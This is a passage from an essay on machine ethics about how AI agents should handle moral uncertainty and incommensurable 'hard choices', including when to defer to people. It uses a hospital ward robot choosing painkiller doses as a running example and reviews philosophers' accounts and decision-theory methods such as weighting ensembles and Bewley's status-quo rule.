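The main argument for combining the theories and acting on the result is that an agent often has to decide promptly. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) models a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. New supplies arrive in two hours, and in each hour of waiting he has a 60% chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin now has an expected utility of −5, including the risk to Carla. Waiting an hour and then taking it has −8, and waiting for the delivery has −8.4. A rule against theft would still favour waiting, so an agent that waits is following that rule rather than staying neutral between the two theories. Similarly, a ward robot that withholds the dose while it seeks advice is already following the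 rule against hastening death.

Kolker and colleagues also offer a way to choose without putting the theories on a common scale. Their planner checks, for each possible outcome of an action, whether another action would foreseeably have carried less risk of doing wrong under any of the theories. If one would have, regret is justified in that outcome. The planner then picks the action least likely to end in justified regret. The people who approve the system can rank the theories instead of supplying exact credences.

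Time pressure may also affect how much weight a theory deserves. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin, and will lose both if it deliberates too long. It calculates that the insulin will save more lives, but with more time it would have realised that the blockade was likely to end soon. Szabo and Modgil would reduce the credence in utilitarianism when the robot scores the option of saving the insulin, because it can't reliably forecast the consequences of that option.

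Szabo and Modgil show that letting an agent's credences in moral theories differ between options can lead it to reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose two theories rate option A at 10 and 2, and option B at 9 and 1. If the agent's credences in the theories are 10% and 90% when it evaluates A, but 50% each when it evaluates B, then A averages 2.8 and B averages 5, so the agent chooses B. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a flaw, but it is a good reason to account for factual doubts in the agent's forecasts instead of its credences. The robot's doubt about the blockade is factual, so it could lower its forecast of the lives saved and leave its credence in utilitarianism unchanged.

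Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, warns that if machines never made morally contested decisions, people would lose most of AI's potential benefits, including its speed. Self-driving cars, for example, may face unavoidable crashes, and people disagree about whom the cars should protect. Some researchers argue that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, because philosophers show no sign of agreeing on one theory.

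The case for deferring starts from the fact that combining moral views is itself a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that designers can't escape this by polling the public, since they still have to choose whose views count, how to measure them and which voting rule to use. In one of their examples, a moderation system must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. The child's dignity counts against keeping it up, while public access and historical memory count in favour. If an option needs two considerations in its favour, the system may keep the photograph up. If any consideration against an option can veto it, neither option may be permissible, and the system might then pick the less objectionable one, ask a person or defer. Given the same considerations, whether the system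 defers depends on a rule that its designers chose.

How the system should use a person's answer is also a moral question. Robinson distinguishes three ways to handle moral disagreement: treating people's views as evidence of the moral truth, seeking a fair compromise between them, or applying a moral principle regardless of what people think. A robot looking for evidence of the moral truth would page whoever had the best moral judgement. One seeking a compromise might consult everyone affected, including the patient's daughter. One applying the principle that patients may accept or refuse pain relief for themselves would go back to the patient, who has already asked for the dose.

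Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose a rule for when an agent should hand over such decisions. Their system rescales each theory's scores to between 0 and 1 and maximises expected choiceworthiness within fixed limits. If a small change in the credences would reverse the result, the system treats the options as having no settled exchange rate, and either presents a few of them to a person or escalates. So far they have only a small test of whether a system follows this procedure, not of whether it handles the right cases.

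When the theories disagree and there are only two options, the trigger doesn't account for the stakes, because after rescaling the choice always flips at 50% credence. The robot would escalate a trivial choice if its credences were 51% and 49%, but could decide the dying patient's case alone if they were 80% and 20%. A trigger based on authority would have the robot page the doctor before any dose that might hasten death, even at 99% credence, because confidence in a moral theory doesn't give the robot the right to impose it on a patient.

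## What if neither option is better and more information would not help?

Even designers who knew every relevant fact and had settled on one moral theory could face a choice with no best option. The standard example comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who badly needed him, and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. Wang points out that the student could have known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still have found neither option better.

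That doesn't make the options equally good. Suppose the student hears of a slightly safer route to Britain, and that three things are true:

1. Leaving by the old route is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Leaving by the safer route is better than leaving by the old one.
3. Leaving by the safer route is still not better than staying.

If leaving by the old route were exactly as good as staying, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the third statement would be false. So the options are incommensurable. Philosophers call this argument the *small improvement test*.

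The ward robot's choice between relief and alertness passes the test if a range of weightings is reasonable. With weights on relief between 1/3 and 2/3, the dose was worth between −1.3 and +3.3, and withholding it was worth 0. A slightly better drug that added 0.5 under every weighting would shift the range to between −0.8 and +3.8, so the better option would still depend on the weighting. A drug that added 1.5 would be better than withholding under every weighting in the range.

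### What the test reveals

Epistemicists think that people who accept all three statements have mistaken not knowing the ranking for there being no ranking. The ward example gives this view some support. A robot that doesn't know when the patient had the first dose can't tell whether giving a second would turn out better than withholding it, and a slightly better drug wouldn't help it tell, even though in that case there is a fact that settles the question.

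The philosopher Ruth Chang replies with cases where it is hard to see what fact could be missing. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she imagines someone who has just tasted a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still isn't tastier than the sorbet. People have authority, within a small margin of error, over what tastes good to them at the moment, and if the improvement falls within that margin, Chang suggests adding more cream. She makes the same argument about a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. The argument is harder to extend to careers or wars, because nobody has that kind of authority over how good a career would be.

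Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. John Broome applies this idea to Sartre's student in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter of a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey to Britain were easy, and staying would definitely be better if it were nearly hopeless. For journeys in between, there are several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and they give different answers, so it is neither true nor false that leaving is better.

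Broome once supported the vagueness view with a principle about comparisons. If staying is definitely not better than leaving, but leaving might count as better than staying, then leaving has an advantage and should definitely be better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, which makes France definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, which makes France definitely not large. Broome thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases, and Elson (2017) defends the vagueness view without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports a simpler argument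 that words such as "better" are vague anyway, so we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

On a third account, the options are *incomparable*, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Joseph Raz, its best-known defender, gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. He thinks reason permits either, because neither is worse. Chang objects that people sometimes conclude, after thinking about such a choice, that they have most reason to take one option. She doubts that this could be rational if the options could not be compared.

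Chang thinks the options are *on a par*, which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The difference between two such options has a size but doesn't favour either. (She reserves "incommensurable" for things with no common unit of measurement, which can still be easy to rank.) Her main argument that they are comparable uses a series of imagined sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. One small step up the series shouldn't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

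Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is as vague as "heap", many harmless steps can lead to a false conclusion.

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher of science and decision theory, was more concerned with how to act while such a conflict is unresolved. In a 1986 book, also called *Hard Choices*, he proposed that an agent keep every way of evaluating its options that it hasn't ruled out. An option is admissible if it is best under at least one of them. If several options are admissible, the agent may use a secondary test, such as choosing the one whose worst result is least bad. Levi also saw a reason to prefer an admissible option that keeps others open. Taking an option doesn't show that it was better or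 resolve the conflict.

Levi's rule can exclude a compromise. Suppose a half dose scores +3 for relief and −3 for alertness. It beats withholding on relief and the full dose on alertness, so neither alternative beats it on both. But the half dose beats withholding only if relief has a weight above 0.5, and beats the full dose only if that weight is below 0.375. No weighting makes the half dose best, so it isn't admissible. The full dose and withholding are both admissible, and a cautious secondary test would choose withholding.

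| Account | How staying and leaving compare | What would end the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One is better or they are equal, but nobody can tell which | Finding out, if that is possible |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Choosing a way to make "better" precise |
| Incomparability | They don't | Choosing without a comparison |
| Parity | Neither is better and they aren't equal | A commitment to one of them |
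| Levi | Each is best under some permissible evaluation | Ruling out some of the evaluations |

### Asking when there is nothing to find out

When a choice is difficult because the agent lacks information, asking a question can resolve it if somebody knows the answer. More information does not help when the difficulty lies in the values themselves, so someone then has to commit to an option, pick one arbitrarily or leave the matter open.

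A robot can rarely be sure whether neither option is better or it just lacks information, so it should look for missing facts first. If the patient's daughter has cancelled her visit, the choice between relief and alertness may not be hard.

Asking the patient can be worthwhile even when no facts are missing, because a patient with no settled preference between sleep and alertness can form one by answering. A report that the first dose was at six can be mistaken, but if the patient would have stated a different preference an hour earlier, neither answer need be wrong. The earlier formula based on the nurse's error rate therefore doesn't apply, since there is no correct answer from which to count errors. Asking the right person also becomes more important, because several people might know when the first dose was, but how much the visit matters is up to the patient.

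Leaving the matter open has a danger, which Broome illustrates with the student. On the first day, the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. He never chose the worse of his two options, but he ends up with a journey definitely worse than the one he turned down.

The ward robot could do the same. Suppose it withholds the dose at ten in the evening, when giving it would score +8 for relief and −6 for alertness, and reconsiders at two in the morning. Less of the night is left and the patient would be groggy for more of the visit, so the scores are now +6 and −7. With the same range of weights, the late dose is worth between −2.7 and +1.7. The choice is still hard, and the robot might now give the dose. The patient would then get less relief and more grogginess than if the robot had given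 it at ten.

Broome thinks people have some protection against this. Someone who has decided to stay usually keeps that intention, and it would be irrational to drop it without reconsidering. But the student may well reconsider. A robot could keep a record of the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them on every count, unless something relevant has changed, such as the patient's pain.

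### Why Chang wants machines to hand hard choices back

Chang advises people to commit or drift. To commit is to put one's will behind some feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. She argues that this creates a new reason to choose the option, which may then be the one the person has most reason to take. To drift is to choose without committing, perhaps because the option is easiest or will please one's parents. She considers both rational, but thinks people create their own reasons only when they commit.

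If Chang is right, a machine can't learn all of someone's values by watching them, because some don't exist until the person chooses. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, directs this argument at the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal, familiar from the off-switch game, that machines should learn people's values from their behaviour. Wang gives a simpler reason why behaviour is poor evidence. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it by deliberating, and a machine can't tell which from the booking alone.

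Chang also objects that current systems treat values like lengths or weights, so they rank one option above the other or declare a tie. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of their choices has to be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents had in mind. Kozlovski (2023) similarly argues in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that people facing hard choices are authors, not detectives looking for an answer.

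A machine might accurately predict a person's commitment and act on the prediction. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang replies that a predicted commitment isn't a commitment. By committing to Harry, a person makes him the best partner for them. If a machine matches them with Harry because they would have committed to him, but they never do, Harry is still only on a par with Tom and Dick. The machine's record of the person's values is then wrong, and its later advice may be too.

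Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices. According to Wang, Chang concludes that they should then stop and wait for a person. She accepts that machines will make decisions for people, as banking software has for years, but wants human input where it matters. The person's commitment would guide the machine afterwards. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project Chang leads to build such systems.

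Chang's case is strongest for decisions that shape the life of the person making them. It is less clear who should commit when donor livers must be shared among thousands of strangers. A committee can adopt a policy, but its commitment doesn't give each patient a reason to accept the result the way a person's own commitment would. Many hard choices are also trivial. Chang's examples include hairstyles and toaster ovens, and few people would want a shopping assistant to wait for them to commit before choosing a toaster.

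She also claims that the way the options compare never by itself makes it permissible to toss a coin in a hard choice, whereas tossing a coin is always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy. The second claim can't be right for an agent that can easily find out more, or whose options differ in expected value. A robot that can read the chart shouldn't toss a coin over the time of the first dose. Her claim about hard choices is also open to dispute. Wang thinks tossing a coin would be quite appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not for Sartre's student.

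### Goodman's hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws the stronger conclusion from Chang's theory that there are choices AI cannot resolve, however intelligent it becomes, and that people shouldn't delegate these choices to it. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number. One number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another, so if two options are on a par, no assignment of numbers represents how they compare.

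Goodman's main example is a system that recommends job applicants and is meant to be fair. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified, and 30 of 100 from another. Recommending every qualified applicant treats them all alike, but the first group gets twice as many recommendations. Recommending 45 from each group makes the numbers equal, but leaves out 15 qualified people from the first and includes 15 unqualified people from the second. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for algorithms, and Goodman cites a proof that three common conditions can't generally all be met at once. He considers some of the definitions on a par, so the designers must commit to one before the system can apply it.

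Definitions of fairness do conflict, but that doesn't show parity between them. A job with slightly better pay but a two-hour commute also involves a trade-off, and most people would still call it worse than a similar job next door. Likewise, one definition of fairness might be better for hiring and another for granting bail. People who disagree about fairness may also disagree morally, and one side could be right.

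Goodman claims too much for his argument about numbers. A single score can't represent parity, but an agent can keep a set of acceptable weightings and avoid ranking options when those weightings disagree. Wang notes that Goodman considers only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. An advanced language model can already explain why a choice is hard, though Wang doubts that this amounts to facing a hard choice. If Goodman is right, a machine can still select an option, but it can't truthfully present that option as the better one.

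### Handing over, picking or resolving

Wang lists three ways to deal with a hard choice once an agent has identified it.

| Response | What the ward robot does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the choice to a person | Asks the patient, or someone entitled to decide for them | The person may not answer in time |
| Pick at random | Tosses a coin between giving the dose and withholding it | Nobody stands behind the result |
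| Let the agent resolve it | Revises how much weight it gives to relief | Its objectives may come apart from people's |

The obvious objection to handing hard choices to a person is that it is too slow. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk in a single journey, and someone who had to settle each one would be better off driving the car themselves. Handing control back halfway through a manoeuvre could also cause a crash. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some military and medical systems. He recommends concentrating on agents that make decisions less often or have more time to make them.

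People can sometimes commit in advance, as the doctor does by writing an order for a second dose. A patient could decide at bedtime how much alertness to give up for relief. But Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, argue that robots cannot create reasons by committing. They also doubt that designers or users can reliably do this on an autonomous robot's behalf, since nobody is well placed to settle in advance all the cases it will meet.

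Picking at random is fast, takes little computation, and may be fairer than a hidden bias. But the agent's reasons then no longer determine its action, so Wang thinks a coin toss partly releases the agent from responsibility. This matters little when choosing a holiday, but a patient who spent the night in pain because of a coin toss might reasonably ask why nobody had woken them. A random choice should be limited to options that some acceptable weighting favours. Repeated tosses could also lead to the late dose, which was worse on both counts.

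The third response faces what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. He defines resolving a hard choice as going from having no preference to having one, through deliberation that changes the agent itself. Sartre's student could do this by becoming someone who put the war first. A robot that tosses a coin or switches to one fixed weighting selects an action without resolving the choice in this sense. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but only by rules that people designed for human purposes.

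This may not be a difference in kind, because people's ways of changing their minds also come partly from outside influences such as their upbringing. Wang accepts that people are influenced in this way, but thinks they don't usually revise their aims to serve a higher authority. He also grants that resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes to an agent's objectives. Those limits are hard to set. If designers specify exactly how the weights may change, they have largely made the choice themselves, but if they don't, the agent may adopt priorities that nobody approved.

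Wang sees a case for allowing agents to have changeable objectives if no person is available and a random choice would be inappropriate. He sees another if AI agents could be morally or legally accountable for their choices, which he calls a big "if". However, such agents could pursue aims that people don't share, and their decisions would be harder to explain. Perhaps people should make some trade-offs themselves, even if a machine could make them.

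In the ward example, one such decision could affect many later patients. Suppose the robot gives relief a weight of 0.43, which makes giving the dose and withholding it equally good. One night it decides to give the dose and, like a person making a commitment, raises the weight to 0.5. The dose is now worth +1, so every later patient with the same two scores gets it. The robot's new priority would govern the nights of patients who might have chosen to stay awake, whereas a person's commitment governs that person's own life.

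## Can an agent be built to recognise choices of this kind?

An agent has to recognise a hard choice before it can hand it to a person, toss a coin over it or try to resolve it. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, an earlier version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current agents can't recognise hard choices. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem* and attributes it to the methods that engineers use to balance several objectives.

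Suppose the ward robot has to choose between two painkillers and knows exactly what each would do for the patient. Drug A scores 8 for relief and 2 for safety, and drug B scores 3 and 7. Reasonable people would give relief a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and give the rest to safety, so they disagree about which drug is better. Checking the patient's chart or running a blood test would not settle the disagreement.

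### Why the usual methods miss hard choices

Most engineers would pick one weighting and add up the scores. With equal weights, both drugs get 5, so the robot registers a tie, as it would between two identical packets of drug A. If A's relief score rises to 8.5, A gets 5.25 and the robot gives it without hesitation. With any weight other than 0.5, the original scores don't produce a tie. Either way, the weighted sum has the limitation that Goodman found in any single score.

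Another method keeps the objectives separate and finds the *Pareto front*, the options that no other option beats on every objective. Both drugs are on the front, because A brings more relief and B is safer. But both would still be on it if A scored 100 for relief, even though hardly anyone would then call the choice hard. Two identical packets would both be on it too. A robot that paged a nurse whenever the front held more than one option would therefore page one for almost every choice.

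A third possible signal is *policy entropy*. Many agents choose at random, using probabilities they have learned, and entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An agent that chooses each of two drugs with probability one half has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always picks the same drug has an entropy of 0. An agent choosing between identical packets could also have an entropy of 1 bit, as could one that has barely started training and has not yet learned what either drug does. Designers often reward high entropy during training to keep an agent exploring, which raises its entropy for reasons unrelated to the options.

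Some evidence suggests that randomness in a model's answers is a poor guide to how contested a question is. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models' judgements about allocating kidneys with people's. The models often agreed with the majority in clear cases, but where people persistently disagreed, the models tended to settle on one recommendation. Their answers didn't vary in the way people's did.

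Engineers could instead train an agent on examples of people being undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuning models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but they still didn't fully match people in when they did so. The examples are also ambiguous about why someone is undecided. A patient who can't choose between two drugs may lack information, dread both or see no difference between them.

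### Asking every acceptable weighting

Wang's preferred remedy is an ensemble in which each member uses a different acceptable weighting. The agent ranks one option above another only if every member does. If w is the weight on relief, drug A's lead over drug B is

5w − 5(1 − w) = 10w − 5

which is −1 when w is 0.4 and +1 when w is 0.6. The members disagree, so the agent ranks neither drug above the other. The table shows what happens as A's relief changes.

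| A's relief | A's lead at a weight of 0.4 | A's lead at a weight of 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.8 | −0.2 | B is better |
| 8 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Neither is better |
| 8.5 | −0.8 | +1.3 | Neither is better |
| 11 | +0.2 | +2.8 | A is better |

The choice passes the small improvement test because raising A's relief from 8 to 8.5 doesn't settle it. Two identical packets would tie under every weighting, so the agent can tell equality from a hard choice. A's lead changes linearly with the weight, so the agent only needs to check the two ends of the range rather than hundreds of weightings. With more objectives, it would check the corners of the set of acceptable weightings.

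The two earlier methods are the extreme cases of this one. If the range shrinks to a single weight, the ensemble becomes a weighted sum. If the range includes every weight from 0 to 1, the ensemble ranks one option above another only when the Pareto method would.

Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, the members of this one should make the same predictions and differ only in how they weight relief and safety. Training a separate network for each weighting would add disagreements caused by random differences in training. It would be cleaner to train one set of predictions for relief and one for safety, then apply the weights. In tasks with several steps, each member's estimates must also assume that the whole ensemble will choose the agent's later actions. Otherwise the illusion of control returns, and each member evaluates actions as if it alone will make the later choices.

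*Robust optimisation* also uses a range of weights, but to pick the option whose worst score is highest. A's worst score is 4.4 and B's is 4.6, so the method picks B. If A's relief rose to 9, A's worst score would be 4.8 and the method would pick A. It always returns an option, so its output never shows that acceptable weightings favour different options.

Even with an ensemble, the robot can mistake a missing fact for a hard choice. Suppose A's safety score of 2 is the average of 5 for patients with healthy kidneys and −1 for the rest, and the robot thinks this patient is equally likely to be in either group. The weightings disagree when they use the average. But if the patient's kidneys are healthy, every weighting favours A, and if they aren't, every weighting favours B. The robot should order a blood test rather than ask the patient to reflect on the value of relief. Before it reports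 a hard choice, it should check whether any fact it could find out would make the weightings agree.

### Preferences with gaps

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The unanimity rule drops this assumption, and there is a well-developed theory of agents with incomplete preferences. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) prove that if such preferences meet certain other conditions, a set of probabilities and utility functions can represent them, often with only one probability or only one utility function. They suggest that an agent with several utility functions may lack confidence in its own tastes, perhaps because it hasn't had time to think them through. A patient woken at three in the morning could be in this position, though Chang would say that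 more thinking doesn't always help.

An agent with gaps in its preferences still needs a rule for what to do. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed that people who can't settle on a single set of probabilities should keep the status quo unless a change is better under every set they consider acceptable. The same rule works for weightings. A patient already taking drug B would stay on it unless A's relief score were above 10.5, and a patient already taking A would stay on it unless that score fell below about 6.3. Two patients with identical needs could therefore get different drugs because they started on different ones. This can be defended, since there is little point in switching a patient's medicine without a clear reason.

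Bewley's rule doesn't help if the status quo is clearly bad. Suppose the patient has had no drug, which scores 0 for relief and 7 for safety. Both A and B beat this under every acceptable weighting, so the robot should give one of them, but the rule doesn't indicate which. Paging a nurse would leave the patient without a drug until the nurse arrived. If the nurse is likely to be slow, the robot should pick a drug.

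Comparing two options at a time is also more lenient than Levi's test, which excluded the half dose because no weighting made it best. The unanimity rule keeps the half dose because, with weights from 1/3 to 2/3, it ranks above the full dose under some weightings and above withholding under others. Benavoli and colleagues treat both tests as reasonable ways to choose. The lenient test seems better for a robot that has to present options to a patient, since the patient might well want the compromise.

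When chance is involved, it is disputed whether an agent must take an option that every weighting favours. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two sealed packets holds drug A and which holds drug B, and something added to the left packet raises its relief score by 0.5. Each drug is equally likely to be in either packet, so every weighting gives the left one a higher expected score. Yet the robot knows that the left drug isn't better than the right one, because half a point doesn't settle the choice between A and B, whichever is on the left. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that an agent with this knowledge isn't required to take the left packet, and that every theory so far defended for agents with sets of value functions gets such cases wrong. A designer needn't settle the dispute, since taking the left packet is permissible on both views.

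### Can someone exploit such an agent?

The classic argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the robot has a dose of the improved drug A, with a relief score of 8.5. A supplier offers to swap it for drug B, then offers to swap B for ordinary A, which scores 8. In each swap, neither drug is better, so the robot may accept. If it accepts both, it ends up with a drug that is worse than its original one under every weighting.

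The supplier could repeat the trick with a slightly weaker version of A each time. If B stayed the same, the robot would stop once A's relief score fell below 6.3, because every weighting would then favour keeping B. But if both drugs got a little worse each round, there would be no limit to the loss. An agent with one fixed weighting can't be exploited this way, at least when it knows what it is getting.

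Defenders of incomplete preferences can reply that the robot was permitted but not required to accept the swaps. That would do little to reassure a hospital, because a robot that tossed a coin over every hard choice would accept both swaps a quarter of the time.

Bewley's rule is a better reply, because the robot would refuse the first swap and keep the improved drug. However, it would also miss some gains. Suppose the robot has ordinary A and knows that it can swap it for B, then swap B for improved A. If it considers one swap at a time, it refuses the first and never gets improved A. To get it, the robot has to compare the result of both swaps with what it has now, and every weighting favours improved A over ordinary A.

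A record of rejected options would stop the robot from giving the late dose, and it also works here because it would let the robot swap improved A for B but not B for ordinary A. The robot has to keep the record between decisions, though. A supplier could still exploit a robot that started each night with an empty memory, or two copies of the same software that didn't share their records.

The realistic danger on a hospital ward is that the robot does this to itself, as it could with the late dose, since nobody else there is likely to run the scheme. Either remedy would help reduce that danger.

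### What forced answers teach a machine

An agent that learns people's values from their choices may never find out that some of those choices were hard. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a person who has two utility functions and makes no mistakes. If someone forces the person to choose between options they can't rank, the person combines the two functions with a weight, and the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that they choose A over B is then approximately

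P(A) = Φ( average lead / (τ × |relief lead − safety lead|) )

Here the average lead is A's lead at the person's usual weight, τ is how much the weight typically varies, and Φ is the normal distribution's formula for turning a score into a probability. Suppose the usual weight is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. The person picks the original drug A half the time and the improved one, whose average lead is 0.25, about 59% of the time. Another drug that beat B by 0.25 on both relief and safety would have the same average lead as the improved drug, but the person would choose it every time.

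A robot that sees a person choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday will treat one of the choices as an error. By the earlier theorem, a robot that is certain of a person's values never hands a decision to that person if they make errors. It would therefore make hard choices itself, although these are the choices Chang most wants it to hand back.

The proof depends on the weight varying at random. Someone who always broke ties in favour of safety would look consistent, and the robot would overestimate how much they cared about safety. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting people say that they can't rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed from the start. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and objects to basing alignment on human preferences at all.

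Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting people answer that neither option is better. In an example with simulated data, a robot given 100 such choices among 60 options learned both of the person's utility functions, up to changes of scale that wouldn't affect the choices. They prove that, with this kind of data, no other action is better than handing the decision to a person who never errs.

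This restores the case for asking, but only in a limited sense. The person in the model keeps the status quo whenever the new option isn't better, as Bewley's rule recommends. Handing over a hard choice therefore always has the same result, and a robot that knew a choice was hard could get that result without asking. Chang sees a benefit in asking because the person might commit to one option, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

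People can also decline to choose because two options are too similar to tell apart. Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish this *indifference* from *conflict* in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options. In conflict, some priorities strongly favour one option and some the other, as when a runaway trolley will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. In indifference, no priority gives much reason either way, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced answer looks the same in both cases. On the ward, the robot should ask when there is conflict and can choose at random when there is indifference.

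Flanigan and Si simulated people who handled indecision in various ways, such as answering at random or always following one priority. Forcing them to answer made the learned preferences much less accurate by some measures and slightly less by others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

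The painkiller example shows why such reports are useful. Suppose a patient prefers B when A's relief score is 6, can't decide when it is 7 or 10, and prefers A when it is 11. If the patient's indecision comes from a range of weights, these four answers place the lower end of the range between 0.38 and 0.42 and the upper end between 0.56 and 0.63. If the robot had forced the patient to choose at 7 and 10, it would have had no reason to infer a range.

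This method misses some priorities because they concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, the staff of a hospital ward might want pain relief not to go disproportionately to the patients who complain loudest. Whether one patient's dose is consistent with that priority depends on what the other patients get. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can miss some priorities of this kind altogether. They suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret their choices.

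### The Oxford project

The Parity Model project, which Chang leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes, aims to turn her theory into software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it among its grants. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* reports that these grants fund 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, the Parity Model project was planned to last a year and use simplified "toy" models.

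In one part of the project, a rule-based system compares job candidates and flags hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee then works out what matters most for the job, and its answer affects how the system makes later decisions. Another part is a prototype app that identifies whether a personal choice described by the user is hard, goes through the values involved and asks what the user might commit to. These accounts describe aims and prototypes, not test results, so they provide no evidence yet that the software flags the right choices.

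Chang told Cherwell that the fix would be expensive and would require a fundamental change to how AI models are built. That seems too pessimistic for a robot that already stores separate scores for relief and safety, because it needs only a range of weights and a check for unanimity. Her claim is more plausible for a language model whose training has combined everything people liked about its answers into one reward, leaving no separate scores to reweight.

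Chang is also involved in an early-stage project to build personalised algorithms that would help senior military commanders recognise hard choices in war games and in the field. Bryce Goodman, who argued that AI can't resolve such choices, leads the project. A personalised algorithm makes sense for someone choosing a career, but a commander's hard choices mostly affect other people, so it is less obvious that the commander's own values should determine which choices count as hard.

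### Who should set the range of weights?

The range determines how often an agent defers rather than deciding alone. The example below shows this for the two painkillers, with A's safety score and both of B's scores unchanged.

| Acceptable weights on relief | Relief scores for A that make the choice hard |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | None (8 is a tie) |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 7.1 to 9.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.3 to 10.5 |
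| 0.3 to 0.7 | 5.1 to 14.7 |
| 0 to 1 | Anything above 3 |

A company whose customers complained about constant paging could narrow the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.49–0.51. The robot would then rarely page anyone, and it might seem to have improved when it had only taken over decisions that patients used to make. Changing the scales could have the same effect. If engineers multiplied every relief score by ten and kept the weights, drug A would win across the whole range. The people who approve the range therefore need to see how it would affect actual choices, not just the numbers.

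For decisions that mainly affect one patient, a hospital could set a range of acceptable weights and let the patient narrow it. Suppose the hospital's range for relief is 0.3 to 0.7. A patient who badly wants to sleep might say at bedtime that relief matters somewhat more than safety, which the robot could record as 0.55 to 0.65. Drug A then scores highest under every remaining weighting, so the robot can give it at three in the morning without waking anyone. The narrower range should apply only to that patient, who should be able to change it.

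Setting a range is harder for a resource that many people share, such as donor livers. Including every weight that anyone supports would give each person a veto over the ranking. If twenty people named weights close to 0.5 and one named 0.1, the range would start at 0.1, and drug A would need a relief score above 48 to win. An agent using that range would also treat disagreement between people as conflict within one person. A public body accountable for the policy is better placed than the engineers to choose the range, and it could leave out weights that it couldn't defend to the patients who would be worse off under them.

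Whoever sets the range will have to ask people about trade-offs, and the answers can depend on the wording. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment on the choice between radiation therapy and surgery for lung cancer. More patients survive radiation at first, but more surgery patients are alive after five years. 18% of people preferred radiation when the figures were given as survival rates, and 44% did when the same figures were given as death rates. A hospital could ask its questions both ways and keep every weight that either set of answers supports. This would widen the range, so the robot would page people more often.

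## Do language-model agents hold back when they should?

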